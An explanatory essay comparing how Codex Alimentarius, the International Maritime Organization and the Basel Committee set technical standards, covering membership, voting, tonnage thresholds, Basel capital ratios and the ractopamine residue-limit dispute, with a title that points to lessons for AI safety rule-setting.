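# Codex Alimentarius, the International Maritime Organization and the Basel Committee: how three intergovernmental bodies set technical standards, and what an AI safety rule-setter could take from them

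## The three bodies and the rules they issue

The Codex Alimentarius Commission (Codex), the International Maritime Organization (IMO) and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision are standard-setters, bodies in which government officials or supervisors agree on technical rules meant for use in many countries. Codex texts cover food matters such as how much pesticide residue a food may carry. IMO texts cover the construction, equipment and running of ships, and Basel texts cover how much loss a bank must be able to absorb. National authorities, not the three bodies, inspect farms, ships and banks under national law, so the effect of a standard depends largely on how far governments write it into their own rules.

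### Codex Alimentarius

Codex grew out of regional attempts at a common food code. Argentina proposed one for Latin America, and Austria pressed for a European one, which was the idea of its postwar food minister, Hans Frenzel. According to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *History*, European states set up a council for their code in 1958, and the council then proposed that the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and World Health Organization (WHO) take over its work. The FAO's conference created the Commission in 1961, the WHO's assembly approved it, and the Commission first met in Rome in 1963. *Sixty years of standard setting*, by the Codex officials Cahill, Wearne and Heilandt, puts attendance at that meeting at thirty countries and sixteen international organizations. It attributes the need for common norms to the postwar growth of farm output and cross-border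 food trade.

That origin explains why Codex has two main aims: to protect consumers' health and to ensure fair practices in the food trade. The UN Atlas of the Oceans' *Codex Alimentarius* adds a third task, coordinating other organizations' work on food standards. The two main aims are usually compatible, but they can conflict, because a limit that one country defends as health protection may look to an exporter like a trade barrier.

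The FAO and the WHO own Codex jointly, and their heads appoint its Secretary together. The FAO houses the staff in Rome, and the Codex budget is part of the FAO's program of work. Besides the Secretary, the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Codex Secretariat* lists six food standards officers, three more on loan from the Republic of Korea and Singapore, one junior officer from Japan, and nine support staff and consultants. In 2025, the FAO reported, its Director-General announced a proposed budget increase of $500,000 for Codex for 2026–27. With about twenty people, the secretariat is too small to write a world food code itself. Its officers circulate drafts and publish committee reports, while delegates from the member countries debate the content in committees. Codex had 189 members in 2023, according to BfR's *Codex Alimentarius Commission*, a page from Germany's federal risk assessment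 institute.

Codex issues standards, guidelines and codes of practice. A standard sets out what a food must be or the maximum amount of a substance it may contain. A code of practice describes how to grow, process or handle food so that it stays safe, and guidelines mostly describe how authorities should carry out tasks such as inspection. Since 1963 Codex has issued hundreds of these texts and, by the Codex Alimentarius Commission's own account, thousands of permitted levels for additives, contaminants and residues. Many of those levels are maximum residue limits (MRLs), the highest concentration of a drug or pesticide residue that a standard allows in a food.

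Each Codex text has a number, and keeping the texts consistent with one another takes work. The general standard for contaminants, CXS 193, is supposed to be the single reference for safety levels of contaminants in food and feed, but the limits for marine toxins in shellfish were in a separate standard, CXS 292, on live and raw bivalve molluscs. Leprêtre reports that the Commission copied those limits into CXS 193 at its 2025 session and asked the committee on fishery products to consider replacing them in CXS 292 with a cross-reference.

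The Commission seeks consensus but can vote if it cannot reach consensus. According to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Amendments to the Procedural Manual*, members took a roll-call vote on an amendment to the voting rule that was meant to clarify the procedure and make consensus easier. An earlier session could not adopt the amendment because it lacked a quorum. Codex texts are voluntary, but two World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements recognize them as reference points in trade disputes.

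### The International Maritime Organization

According to the IMO's *Convention on the International Maritime Organization*, shipping nations had been making safety treaties since the mid-nineteenth century, and a conference in Washington discussed a permanent maritime body as early as 1889. The body was created only after the United Nations was founded. A conference in Geneva adopted its founding convention in March 1948, but the convention took ten years to enter into force because 21 states had to accept it first. The reference publisher EBSCO attributes the delay partly to distrust: some governments saw the new organization as a tool of rich countries that already had large merchant fleets, while many others would accept its authority over safety but wanted to keep control of the economic side of shipping. The organization first met in 1959 as the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative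 Organization and became the IMO in 1982.

The International Maritime Organization's convention directs it to address technical matters affecting ships in international trade and to encourage the "highest practicable standards" of safety, efficient navigation and pollution control. The word "practicable" lets governments argue about cost and feasibility.

The IMO is a specialized agency of the United Nations with 176 member states, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. An Assembly of all members meets every two years, and an elected Council supervises the work between sessions. Two committees open to every member, the Maritime Safety Committee and the Marine Environment Protection Committee, write most of the rules, with seven specialist sub-committees beneath them. The IMO employs some 300 international staff in London, about fifteen times as many as the Codex secretariat. Its budget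 for 2024 and 2025 together came to about £83.7 million, of which members contribute £73.2 million.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) sets rules mainly through treaties, and two of them matter most. The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) sets minimum safety requirements for the construction, equipment and operation of merchant ships. The International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships (MARPOL) limits what ships may discharge into the sea and the air.

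The IMO's first task was to adopt a new version of SOLAS, which it did in 1960. It turned to pollution later, largely in response to events. In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* spilled 120,000 tonnes of oil, and governments spent the following years on measures against tanker accidents. But the IMO notes that routine operations, such as washing out oil tanks and disposing of engine-room waste, were a bigger threat than accidents by tonnage. MARPOL, adopted in 1973 and modified in 1978, therefore covers both, and it extends beyond oil to chemicals, packaged goods, sewage, garbage and air pollution.

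Codes rank below the treaties and hold technical detail too extensive for a convention. A code becomes mandatory when governments amend a treaty to require it. In 2002 they amended SOLAS to require the International Ship and Port Facility Security Code, which took effect in July 2004. The International Safety Management Code, which covers how a shipping company organizes its safety work, became mandatory for passenger ships, tankers and bulk carriers in 1998 and for most other large cargo ships in 2002. Committees also issue non-binding circulars, which contain guidance and agreed interpretations.

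IMO committees can adopt treaty amendments by vote. To amend SOLAS, the Maritime Safety Committee meets in an expanded form that includes countries that have joined the treaty but not the IMO. The treaties and the codes they make mandatory bind the states that have joined those treaties.

### The Basel Committee

The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich economies, created the Basel Committee at the end of 1974 in response to the collapse that year of Bankhaus Herstatt in West Germany and Franklin National Bank in the United States. According to the *History* of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank in Basel that serves central banks, the two collapses exposed how poorly banks' international business was supervised. The Committee first met in February 1975.

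Accounts of what the governors wanted differ somewhat. The Basel Committee's own history emphasizes closing gaps, so that no bank with foreign operations would escape supervision. The economist Charles Goodhart, in his history of the early years, finds that the governors worried first about the turmoil in currency markets after Herstatt and about whether international capital flows could last. By his account, an older group was concerned with how home and host countries should divide supervision. Still, the Committee's first notable paper, the Concordat of 1975, dealt with that division.

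Bank capital became the Committee's main concern only in the 1980s. The Latin American debt crisis had increased fears that the largest banks were growing riskier while holding less capital to absorb losses. No country wanted to tighten its rules alone and leave its banks at a disadvantage, so the members negotiated a common minimum. They published it in July 1988 as the Basel Capital Accord, now known as Basel I. Basel II followed in 2004. Basel III, the response to the financial crisis of 2007–09, came in stages from 2010, and the Committee completed its final revisions of the bank capital rules in 2017 and 2019.

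The Committee is neither an international organization nor a legal person, and its charter is not a treaty, according to the chapter *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance*. Its members are 45 central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, and it answers to a group made up of the heads of those institutions. The BIS provides its secretariat, which is staffed mostly by supervisors on temporary loan from member institutions. The secretariat is one unit of the BIS, which had 670 staff in total in March 2025, according to its *Annual Report* (2025).

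The Basel Committee's *Charter* distinguishes three types of text. Standards set minimum requirements, which the Committee expects members to put fully into national rules for their internationally active banks. Guidelines add detail to the standards. Sound practices describe what supervisors and banks already do, so that others can compare. The standards form the Basel Framework, a consolidated text with coded parts and dated chapters. The part coded RBC covers risk-based capital requirements, and its chapter on calculating the minimum, RBC20, has versions dated January 2019, January 2023 and January 2028. A reader can therefore look up which rule applies on a given day, which is much harder to do with amended treaties.

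The Basel Committee decides by consensus among supervisors. *Bank Capital Reforms* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, cites officials who said that members reach broad agreement rather than decide by a majority or simple vote. When members can't agree, the Committee may let each jurisdiction choose among approved alternatives or keep the existing rule, as it did for the treatment of sovereign debt (banks' lending to governments).

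### The capital ratio

Most Basel rules turn on one fraction:

**capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets**

The 1988 Accord required banks to have capital of at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. Capital is, roughly, the money that shareholders have put into a bank plus the profits it has kept. The bank does not owe this part of its funding to depositors or lenders, so losses reduce it before anyone else goes unpaid. Risk-weighted assets are the bank's loans and investments, each multiplied by a weight for its riskiness.

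Suppose a bank has $100 million in assets and $4 million in capital. It holds $40 million in government bonds with a risk weight of 0%, $40 million in home loans at 50%, and $20 million in business loans at 100% (weights chosen for illustration). Its risk-weighted assets are 0 + 20 + 20 = $40 million, and its capital ratio is 4 ÷ 40, or 10%. If the bank writes off $1 million of the business loans, capital falls to $3 million and risk-weighted assets to $39 million. The ratio drops to 7.7%, below the minimum, and the bank must raise capital or reduce its risky assets.

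The ratio depends heavily on the weights. If the weight on home loans drops from 50% to 25%, the original bank's risk-weighted assets fall to $30 million and its ratio rises to 13.3%, even though its loans and capital are the same. Regulators fix the weights under what Basel calls standardized approaches. Since a 1996 amendment, which applied to trading risks, the Committee has also let banks use their own models for parts of the calculation, subject to supervisors' conditions. Banks therefore have a reason to prefer models that produce lower risk estimates, because these raise the ratio. Basel III added a cruder check, the leverage ratio, which compares capital with total exposures without risk weights. This bank's leverage ratio would be 4% under either set of weights, ignoring items off the balance sheet.

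### How they differ from private standards bodies

Many international standards come from other bodies, above all the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a non-governmental organization founded in 1947. Its members are national standards bodies, some of them private associations. Experts working through these members write voluntary standards by consensus.

ISO differs from Codex, the IMO and Basel in whom its delegates speak for, though Codex and Basel also work through expert committees and issue texts without legal force of their own. The members of the IMO and Codex are states, and their delegations present a national position. Basel representatives speak for a central bank or supervisory agency, and the charter asks that they be senior enough to commit it. GAO's *Bank Capital Reforms* (2026) cites officials of one US member, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation,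 who said that staff attend at the direction of the agency's leaders and need to be able to share those leaders' policy positions. The people who agree a Basel standard thus often work for the authority that will later write the national rule, unlike an engineer on an ISO committee, who may know the subject just as well but has no such rule to write.

Official delegates bring national interests with them. Basel's charter commits members to promote global financial stability "and not solely national interests", yet the GAO found that one aim of the US members in the final Basel III talks was to bring certain rules for foreign banks closer to those that American banks already faced. Supervisors can also commit their own agency but not a legislature, and the standard still has to pass through each country's rule-making process.

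| | Codex | IMO | Basel Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Origin** | FAO and WHO; first met 1963 | Treaty of 1948, in force 1958 | Group of Ten central bank governors, 1974 |
| **Members** | 189 (2023) | 176 states | 45 central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions |
| **Secretariat** | About 20 people, Rome | Some 300, London | Mostly supervisors on loan, at the BIS in Basel |
| **Subject** | Food safety and fair food trade | Ship safety and pollution | Capital and other safeguards of internationally active banks |
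| **Main texts** | Standards, guidelines, codes of practice | Treaties, mandatory codes, circulars | Basel Framework, guidelines, sound practices |
| **Decision rule** | Consensus sought, vote possible | Committees can adopt treaty amendments by vote | Consensus |
| **Legal force** | Voluntary, with WTO recognition | Treaties and mandatory codes bind the states party to them | None; members commit to implement |

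## Who may join, and whose weight counts

Almost any country can join Codex or the IMO, while the Basel Committee picks its own members. Codex and IMO members do not all have equal influence, however. At the IMO, countries with large ship registries can delay a new treaty, and at Codex, a country that cannot pay for travel has little say in the final text.

### Entry rules

The Codex Alimentarius rules of procedure open membership to all members and associate members of FAO or WHO, and a country joins by notifying the head of either organization. Codex Alimentarius' *Who we are* counts 189 members, made up of 188 countries and the European Union. When the EU votes on a matter within its powers, it casts as many votes as it has member states present, and those states do not vote separately.

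Any member of the United Nations may join the IMO by accepting its founding convention. A state outside the UN needs the approval of two-thirds of the IMO's members. The IMO has 176 member states and three associate members. Landlocked states may also join, and Mongolia and Switzerland are both members.

The Basel Committee recommends new members to its oversight body, the Group of Central Bank Governors and Heads of Supervision, and no country can join just by applying or signing an agreement. Under its charter, the test is how much a country's banking sector matters to international financial stability.

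The Basel Committee's *Organisation and governance* lists 45 member institutions, four of which are from the United States. Another 13 are from the EU, including two of the EU's own institutions and 11 from eight of its member countries. South Africa's central bank is the only African member. Because the Committee works by consensus, its four seats do not give the United States four votes, but they let it send four senior officials to each meeting.

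### The 2009 enlargement

The Basel Committee began with the Group of Ten, which despite its name had eleven members. ISLA's *Basel Framework*, a guide from a securities lending association, lists them as Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Luxembourg also took part, and Spain joined in 2001, so thirteen countries wrote Basel II.

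The financial crisis made such a narrow membership hard to defend. In November 2008 the leaders of the G20, a group of large rich and emerging economies, called on the main financial standard-setters to review their membership. The Committee expanded twice in 2009, first admitting Australia, Brazil, China, India, Korea, Mexico and Russia in March. Its chair, the Dutch central banker Nout Wellink, said in a statement carried by the trade site Risk.net that the expansion would help the Committee strengthen regulation worldwide.

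In June the Basel Committee invited the G20 countries still outside it, as well as Hong Kong and Singapore. Global Custodian's *The Basel Committee Invites New Members From G20* lists those G20 countries as Argentina, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. The Committee's oversight body expanded in the same way. The Committee had grown from 13 member jurisdictions to 27 in a few months, and the EU became the 28th in 2014.

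All ten chairs that the Basel Committee lists for 1974 to 2024 came from Western Europe or the United States, so none came from the members that joined in 2009. Leadership below the chair is more mixed. Officials from three of those newer members, Mexico, Hong Kong and South Africa, co-chair three of the Committee's four permanent groups.

Membership can also lose much of its value without formally ending. Russia's central bank is still listed as a member, but the BIS has suspended its access to all meetings and services.

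### How Basel rules reach non-members

Most countries have no seat on the Basel Committee, yet many apply its rules. According to the BIS, the 1988 Accord spread to virtually every country with internationally active banks. No treaty required these countries to adopt it, but several other pressures led them to do so.

The Basel Committee first published its Core Principles for Effective Banking Supervision in 1997. They cover the basics, such as a supervisor's independence and its power to license banks. Officials from several countries then outside the Committee, including Chile, China and Thailand, helped draft them. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank use the principles to assess countries' financial systems. These assessments are compulsory for the financial centers that the IMF considers systemically important and voluntary elsewhere, but a poor result can embarrass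 a government and worry its lenders.

The Core Principles do not oblige a non-member to adopt Basel II or Basel III, but a country that says it follows one of those frameworks can expect assessors to hold it to that claim. This distinction is easily lost in practice, because a finance ministry that wants to reassure investors has good reason to announce the newest framework whether or not its banks need it.

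Markets and foreign regulators add to the pressure. A bank that wants to open a branch abroad must satisfy the host country's supervisor that its home supervisor is competent. Under EU law, an EU bank may treat a loan to a foreign bank as a loan to a regulated bank only if the European Commission has judged the foreign country's rules equivalent to the EU's. Otherwise it must treat the loan like one to an ordinary company, which often carries a higher risk weight. That can tie up more of the lender's capital, and the cost may fall on borrowers whose government had no vote on the standard.

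Non-members can join early discussions of new proposals through the Basel Consultative Group, which includes authorities from some thirty countries without a seat on the Committee, among them Nigeria, Peru and Vietnam. Non-members may also join some working groups as observers. But the members make the decision, and a non-member that dislikes the outcome can only decline to adopt it or adopt part of it. Many adopt the standardized approaches and leave out the rules on banks' own models.

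### Tonnage as weight

Each member has one vote in the IMO's Assembly and committees. Fleet size counts later, during ratification, because a typical IMO convention takes effect only after a minimum number of states have joined and their registered fleets make up a minimum share of world merchant tonnage.

Three countries register nearly half of the world fleet by carrying capacity. At the start of 2024, Liberia had about 17%, Panama about 16% and the Marshall Islands about 13%, according to the UN's trade and development body. Foreign companies own nearly all of these ships. Greek owners control roughly a sixth of the world fleet but register most of it abroad, so most of their tonnage adds to the weight of other governments.

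Together the three registries hold about 46% of the fleet. If all three stayed out of a treaty with a 50% threshold, it would need states holding 50 of the remaining 54 percentage points to join, or 93% of the rest of the fleet. The table repeats this calculation for four conventions. The results are approximate because the calculation uses carrying capacity, while the treaties count gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's volume.

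| Convention | States required | Share of world tonnage required | Share of the other fleets needed if the three largest registries stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SOLAS (1974)** | 25 | 50% | 93% |
| **MARPOL (1973/78)** | 15 | 50% | 93% |
| **Ballast water (2004)** | 30 | 35% | 65% |
| **Ship recycling (2009)** | 15 | 40% | 74% |

The Hong Kong Convention, which regulates the breaking up of old ships, shows how this works. Much of that work takes place on beaches in South Asia. By early 2023, 20 states had joined, five more than necessary, but they had only about 30% of world tonnage, too little for the treaty to take effect. Liberia and Bangladesh joined on June 26, 2023, raising the total to 22 states and about 46% of tonnage. Nearly all of the added tonnage was Liberia's. The treaty took effect two years later, sixteen years after its adoption.

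Bangladesh mattered because of the convention's third condition, which required the parties' peak annual recycling volume over the previous ten years to equal at least 3% of their combined fleets. Liberia's arrival made this harder to meet, because it enlarged the fleets without adding any recycling yards. Bangladesh, one of the largest shipbreaking countries, supplied the missing volume. The drafters had in effect given weight to both the states that register ships and the states that scrap them, and the treaty would have been pointless without either.

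Tonnage thresholds stop a treaty from binding only a small part of the fleet, whose owners would then compete at a disadvantage. They also let a few registries delay a rule that most governments support. (Tonnage counts again in amendments, many of which take effect unless enough states object.)

The IMO Council also gives shipping interests some weight. Ten of its seats go to states with the largest interest in providing international shipping services. For 2026–27 the Assembly elected Liberia and Panama to this group, along with China, Greece, Italy, Japan, Norway, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States (IMO, 2025). The Assembly evidently does not go by registered tonnage alone, since the Marshall Islands is not in the group despite its large fleet, while the United States is, with well under 1% of world tonnage under its flag.

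### Who attends Codex

A country's influence in Codex depends on sending someone to the meetings who has read the papers, as there is no equivalent of tonnage. Governments pay for their own delegations, and each drafting committee meets in the country that hosts it. A country that wants a say on both veterinary drugs and food additives may have to send specialists to two continents in the same year.

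Delegates from more than 100 countries attended the Commission's meeting in Rome in November 2025, according to *Looking back at the 48th Codex Alimentarius Commission* by COLEAD, an organization that works with farm exporters in developing countries. If the figure was close to 100, more than 80 members were missing. The Commission needs only a fifth of its members present for ordinary business, now 38, but it needs a majority present, or 95, to change its own rules, which explains how the amendment to the voting rule could fail for lack of a quorum.

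The absence of some members can decide a close vote. In 2012 the Codex Commission adopted residue limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes livestock leaner, by 69 votes to 67, with more than 40 members casting no vote.

The FAO and the WHO set up the Codex Trust Fund in 2003 to help poorer countries take part. In its first phase, which ended in 2015, it largely paid for delegates' travel. This helped more delegates attend, but they also needed residue data and a considered national position, and many countries had no office to prepare either. The second phase, which began in 2016, therefore gives countries multi-year grants to build that capacity, for instance by setting up a national Codex committee that brings together ministries, scientists and producers.

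Remote work has somewhat lowered the cost of taking part. According to Codex Alimentarius' *The Codex family meets to adopt new texts, reflect, and look ahead*, the Codex Secretary, Sarah Cahill, quoted a report at the opening of the July 2026 session that credited new ways of working with broadening participation. The committee on milk products, for example, scheduled its autumn 2026 session to take place entirely by correspondence. This saves on flights but does little for a ministry with nobody free to write comments.

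Countries also coordinate in groups. During the July session The Gambia, which coordinates the African group, gathered African ambassadors in Geneva to build support for Codex work, according to Codex Alimentarius (2026). Arab countries held preparatory meetings beforehand. The EU does this most systematically. The Council of the European Union's *Notice of Meeting and Provisional Agenda* (2026) called member states together at 8:30 on the morning the session opened, with more coordination meetings to follow. A bloc that arrives with an agreed position and up to 27 votes has a large advantage over a single delegate covering the whole agenda.

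### The United States after leaving the WHO

The United States left the WHO on January 22, 2026, a year after President Trump ordered the withdrawal. The WHO and the FAO are Codex's parent organizations, so the order also raised doubts about American participation in Codex. The food law scholar Fortin, in *What a U.S. withdrawal from the WHO means for its participation*, called the effect unclear and warned that a ban on contact with the WHO might extend to Codex meetings. He expected the EU, China and Russia to gain influence if it did. Farm and food businesses were also worried. CropLife America's *CLA, Ag Partners Call for Strong U.S. Presence in FAO* describes an April 2025 letter in which 55 organizations urged the government to stay in the FAO and keep a leading role in Codex.

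So far the United States has stayed active in Codex. It keeps its seat under the "and/or" in the membership rule because it remains in the FAO. In January 2026 the president ordered withdrawal from 66 more international bodies, but the list in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) does not include the FAO, Codex or the IMO. Two weeks after the WHO exit, the US Codex Office announced that the country would host the committee on veterinary drug residues in Minneapolis in March and attend "as a member country of Codex". A senior agriculture official opened the meeting by video. In May the office named a delegate to the July session in Geneva, and it later invited comments on draft US positions for the milk committee.

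The United States also still proposes texts. *Labelling guidelines pushed by the USA risk child health and survival* (2026), from IBFAN, a network that campaigns on infant feeding, attacked US-proposed guidelines that would let authorities grant "flexibility" on food labels. The complaint is good evidence that other participants still regard the United States as influential.

The withdrawal may matter more for the scientific work behind the standards. The US health department, HHS, announced that the country had ended official participation in WHO-sponsored committees and technical working groups. Fortin was most concerned about the expert committees that the FAO and the WHO run jointly, where American scientists have often been prominent. The withdrawal may also affect Codex's funding, because the WHO helps fund Codex from its regular budget and has lost US dues that averaged about $111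 million a year.

### Small clubs and universal membership

Basel's record only partly supports the claim, made by supporters of small clubs, that fewer members can agree faster, especially when they are specialists who know and trust one another. The Committee had thirteen member countries when it took five years, from 1999 to 2004, to go from a first proposal to Basel II. After doubling in size, it agreed the core of Basel III by the end of 2010. The comparison suggests that political urgency can matter more than the number of members, at least in this range. It does not show that larger groups are quicker, because the financial crisis sped up work on Basel III.

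The argument from competence and trust is stronger. Basel's delegates are senior supervisors and central bankers, who can discuss weaknesses in their own banking systems with less fear of a leak than they would have among 189 delegations. There is little direct evidence of how much this candor improves the rules, because the meetings are private.

The main argument for universal membership is that it leaves fewer countries where the rules don't apply. A shipowner can move a vessel to another registry quickly and cheaply, so a safety treaty confined to the rich maritime countries would drive ships out of their registries. SOLAS now covers about 99% of world tonnage, which the countries that own most of the ships could not have achieved without the countries that register them. Open membership does not guarantee such coverage, because states can join the IMO without ratifying its treaties,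 as the long wait for the Hong Kong Convention to take effect shows.

Universal bodies also have a better claim to legitimacy, because countries that must live with a rule had a chance to shape it. That claim is weaker when 80 members may be missing from the session that adopts the rule. Even so, an absent Codex member can vote the following year, unlike a country outside the Basel Committee.

A body with restricted membership can set banking standards largely because the business is so concentrated. Every bank on the 2025 official list of global systemically important banks, those whose failure could do the most damage across borders, has its headquarters in a Committee member's jurisdiction. These banks also need access to dollar, euro and sterling markets, which Committee members supervise, so they would gain much less by moving their head office to a country with looser rules than a shipowner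 gains by registering a ship under another flag.

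## How scientific assessment is kept apart from political choice

Codex separates risk assessment, the scientific estimate of how likely and how serious a harm is, from risk management, the policy choice of what to do about it. Independent experts do the toxicology, and government delegates decide which limits to adopt. The IMO and the Basel Committee do not separate the two as clearly, and much of their evidence comes from governments, industry associations or banks with a stake in the rule.

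### The expert committees

The FAO and the WHO convene three groups of experts to advise Codex. The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA) assesses additives, contaminants and veterinary drugs. The Joint FAO/WHO Meeting on Pesticide Residues (JMPR) assesses pesticides, and the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Meetings on Microbiological Risk Assessment (JEMRA) assess bacteria and other microbes.

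Work on a veterinary drug starts when the Codex committee on veterinary drug residues, whose members are national delegates, puts the drug on a priority list. JECFA's secretariat then calls for data, most of which usually comes from the manufacturer. JECFA's experts work out how much of the drug a person can safely eat and recommend residue limits. The delegates debate those limits and send them to the Commission, which can adopt them, hold them or send them back. Governments may ask JECFA to reconsider its findings, but they cannot edit them.

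The FAO and the WHO advertise for experts and keep a roster of those who qualify. They pick a panel for each meeting according to the skills it needs, with some regard to regional balance. Panel members serve as individuals, even if they work for a government agency. Before the meeting they declare consulting work, research funding, shares and similar interests, and the secretariat decides whether any of these should keep them out of the meeting or out of one discussion. The WHO also publishes the proposed names so that outsiders can object. Screening for conflicts of interest still depends heavily on what the experts choose to disclose.

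JMPR's work on the insecticide broflanilide shows how an assessment can answer a government's objection. In 2023 Egypt and the United Arab Emirates entered reservations to new limits for it, and Leprêtre reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency had found it likely to cause cancer in humans. JMPR had already considered the tumors, which appeared in rats at 95 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. That is 4,750 times the daily intake JMPR had set for people, 0.02 milligrams per kilogram, and the experts judged the margin wide enough. JEMRA cannot rely on a set daily intake in this way, because bacteria multiply in food. It instead estimates how often a serving will make someone ill and how much different controls would help.

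When farmers use a chemical on both crops and animals, JECFA and JMPR can assess it separately and arrive at different limits for the same meat. In 2025 the Commission set up a working group to reconcile such differences. According to Leprêtre, the group may recommend the higher limit.

Paying for scientific advice is a persistent problem. In 2012 the United States and the EU, opponents in most of what follows, jointly asked for more funding for the expert committees. In 2025 the Commission was still urging the WHO to fund scientific advice adequately.

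### From six volunteers to a limit for liver

Ractopamine, the livestock drug whose limits Codex adopted by a margin of two votes in 2012, is the best-documented test of this design. It is a beta-agonist, a class of drugs that includes common asthma medicines and can speed up the heart. JECFA first examined it in the early 1990s but could not find a dose that had no effect, so it asked for more data.

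JECFA received the data in time for a second evaluation of ractopamine in 2004, which Ungemach describes in *Ractopamine (addendum)*. Six healthy men had taken single doses, two days apart, that rose from 67 to 597 micrograms (millionths of a gram, µg) per kilogram of body weight. Their heart rate and the volume of blood their hearts pumped increased with the dose. At the lowest dose, 67 µg per kilogram, even the most sensitive measures, such as the length of each heartbeat's contraction, showed no clear change, so JECFA took this as the dose without effect.

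The committee then divided by a safety factor. It used 10 for ordinary differences between people and another 5 to protect sensitive individuals and to allow for the small number of volunteers:

**67 ÷ (10 × 5) = 1.34, rounded down to 1 µg per kilogram of body weight per day**

This is the acceptable daily intake (ADI), the amount a person can eat every day for life without appreciable risk. For someone who weighs 60 kilograms, it is 60 µg.

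JECFA derived the residue limits from the residues left in animals when farmers use the drug as directed, and only then checked the result against the ADI. MacNeil and Soback, in *Ractopamine Hydrochloride*, pooled studies of pigs slaughtered twelve hours after their last medicated feed. The kidneys contained an average of 27.6 µg per kilogram, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 22.1. MacNeil and Soback converted the figures to the pure form of the drug, added three standard deviations to the average and arrived at a limit of 90 µg per kilogram. Most of that limit is therefore an allowance for variation between animals. The same method gave 40 for liver. Muscle and fat held so little of the drug that JECFA set their limit at 10, twice the smallest amount that an ordinary laboratory could reliably measure.

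JECFA checked the limits by assuming that a person eats half a kilogram of meat and offal a day, all of it containing the most residue allowed. Laboratories test only for the unchanged drug, but the animal's body turns much of it into other compounds, so JECFA multiplied the liver figure by 5 and the kidney figure by 6 to account for all the residue.

| Food | Limit (µg/kg) | Eaten per day | Multiplier for total residue | Daily intake (µg) |
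|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Muscle** | 10 | 300 g | 1 | 3.0 |
| **Liver** | 40 | 100 g | 5 | 20.0 |
| **Kidney** | 90 | 50 g | 6 | 27.0 |
| **Fat** | 10 | 50 g | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | | 500 g | | **50.5** |

The total of 50.5 µg is 84% of the 60 µg allowed under the acceptable daily intake (ADI). Liver and kidney account for 47 µg of it, so a person who eats only steak and pork chops stays far below the ADI, while a person who eats a lot of kidney might exceed it.

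### Years of deadlock

The EU has banned beta-agonists for growth promotion since 1996. Because of that ban, the European Commission opposed the limits in the veterinary drug committee. The committee noted that this was not a scientific argument and sent the limits on for final adoption in 2008. The European Commission then asked its own scientific agency, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), to review JECFA's work.

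EFSA's *Safety evaluation of ractopamine* (2009) agreed with JECFA that the drug was unlikely to cause cancer, but it rejected JECFA's ADI. The researchers had designed the trial with six men to choose doses for a larger study, and everyone involved knew which dose each man was getting. EFSA's panel could not be sure that the lowest dose had no effect. When it estimated a safe dose statistically from the same data, the lower bound was zero. The panel also refused to make up for this uncertainty with a bigger safety factor, because the choice of factor would have been more or less arbitrary. It concluded that nobody could propose residue limits without an ADI.

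According to *The Codex Perspective on Ractopamine* (Anson, 2009), China's delegates objected to the draft limits on dietary grounds at the 2009 session. They reported residues above the limits in muscle, liver and kidney and very high levels in lungs, and pointed out that people in China and other Asian countries regularly eat internal organs. The Commission asked JECFA to examine the data.

For lack of time and money, JECFA met electronically, with a panel of five experts who worked in France, Germany, Britain and the United States (FAO 2010). They judged the Chinese data to be of acceptable quality. With JECFA's usual food basket, the study with the highest residues gave an intake of about 31 µg a day, roughly half the ADI. Replacing the usual offal with 200 grams of kidney, an amount that the heaviest kidney eaters in a Chinese survey ate, raised the intake to about 61 µg, just over the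 ADI. In one simulation with 300 grams of lung a day, the highest intakes reached twenty times the ADI.

JECFA nevertheless concluded that the limits for muscle, liver, kidney and fat were compatible with the ADI, and it recommended no change. It later dismissed the concern about lungs as well, reasoning that people who eat lung generally eat it instead of muscle (*Codex focus on science in ractopamine debate*, 2012).

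The Commission still failed to agree on the limits in 2010, and its chair set up an informal group of eleven members, including the United States, the EU and China, to look for a compromise. In 2011 the United States asked for a vote. Members chose a secret ballot by 64 to 54, then decided by 68 to 59 not to vote on the limits (Alemanno and Capodieci, 2012, *Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance*).

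A year later Ghana asked again. USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) records three ballots. Members voted 92 to 41 to vote in secret, 68 to 64 to proceed, and 69 to 67 to adopt the limits. The EU and eight other countries entered reservations. WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* (2012) adds that seven members abstained.

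### What importers did next

Taiwan moved first, announcing plans in August 2012, a month after the vote, to allow ractopamine residues in imported beef. It extended this to pork in 2021. Most of the large opponents did not follow. Russia began to require proof that meat was free of ractopamine, which kept out most American beef and pork in early 2013. China and the EU kept their bans.

Exporters adapted to the importers. Several large American meat companies, including JBS and Tyson in 2019 and 2020, stopped buying pigs raised on ractopamine, largely so that they could sell to China. Alemanno and Capodieci had expected the new standard to lead the WTO to rule against countries with zero tolerance, but no such ruling came in the following decade. At least for a big importer, market power mattered more than the Codex limit.

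### Whether politics overrode science

American officials and farm groups thought that politics had held up finished scientific work. Their best evidence is that the EU opposed the limits before its own scientists had reviewed the drug. The EU's ban also covered a whole class of substances, so no ADI would have satisfied it. In 2012 the EU and others even opposed asking JECFA to assess zilpaterol, a related drug for cattle, because they intended to block the resulting limits anyway. The Commission went ahead with the request on the advice of the FAO's lawyers. Ractopamine was not unique, as limits for a hormone that raises milk yields had been waiting at the last step since 1995.

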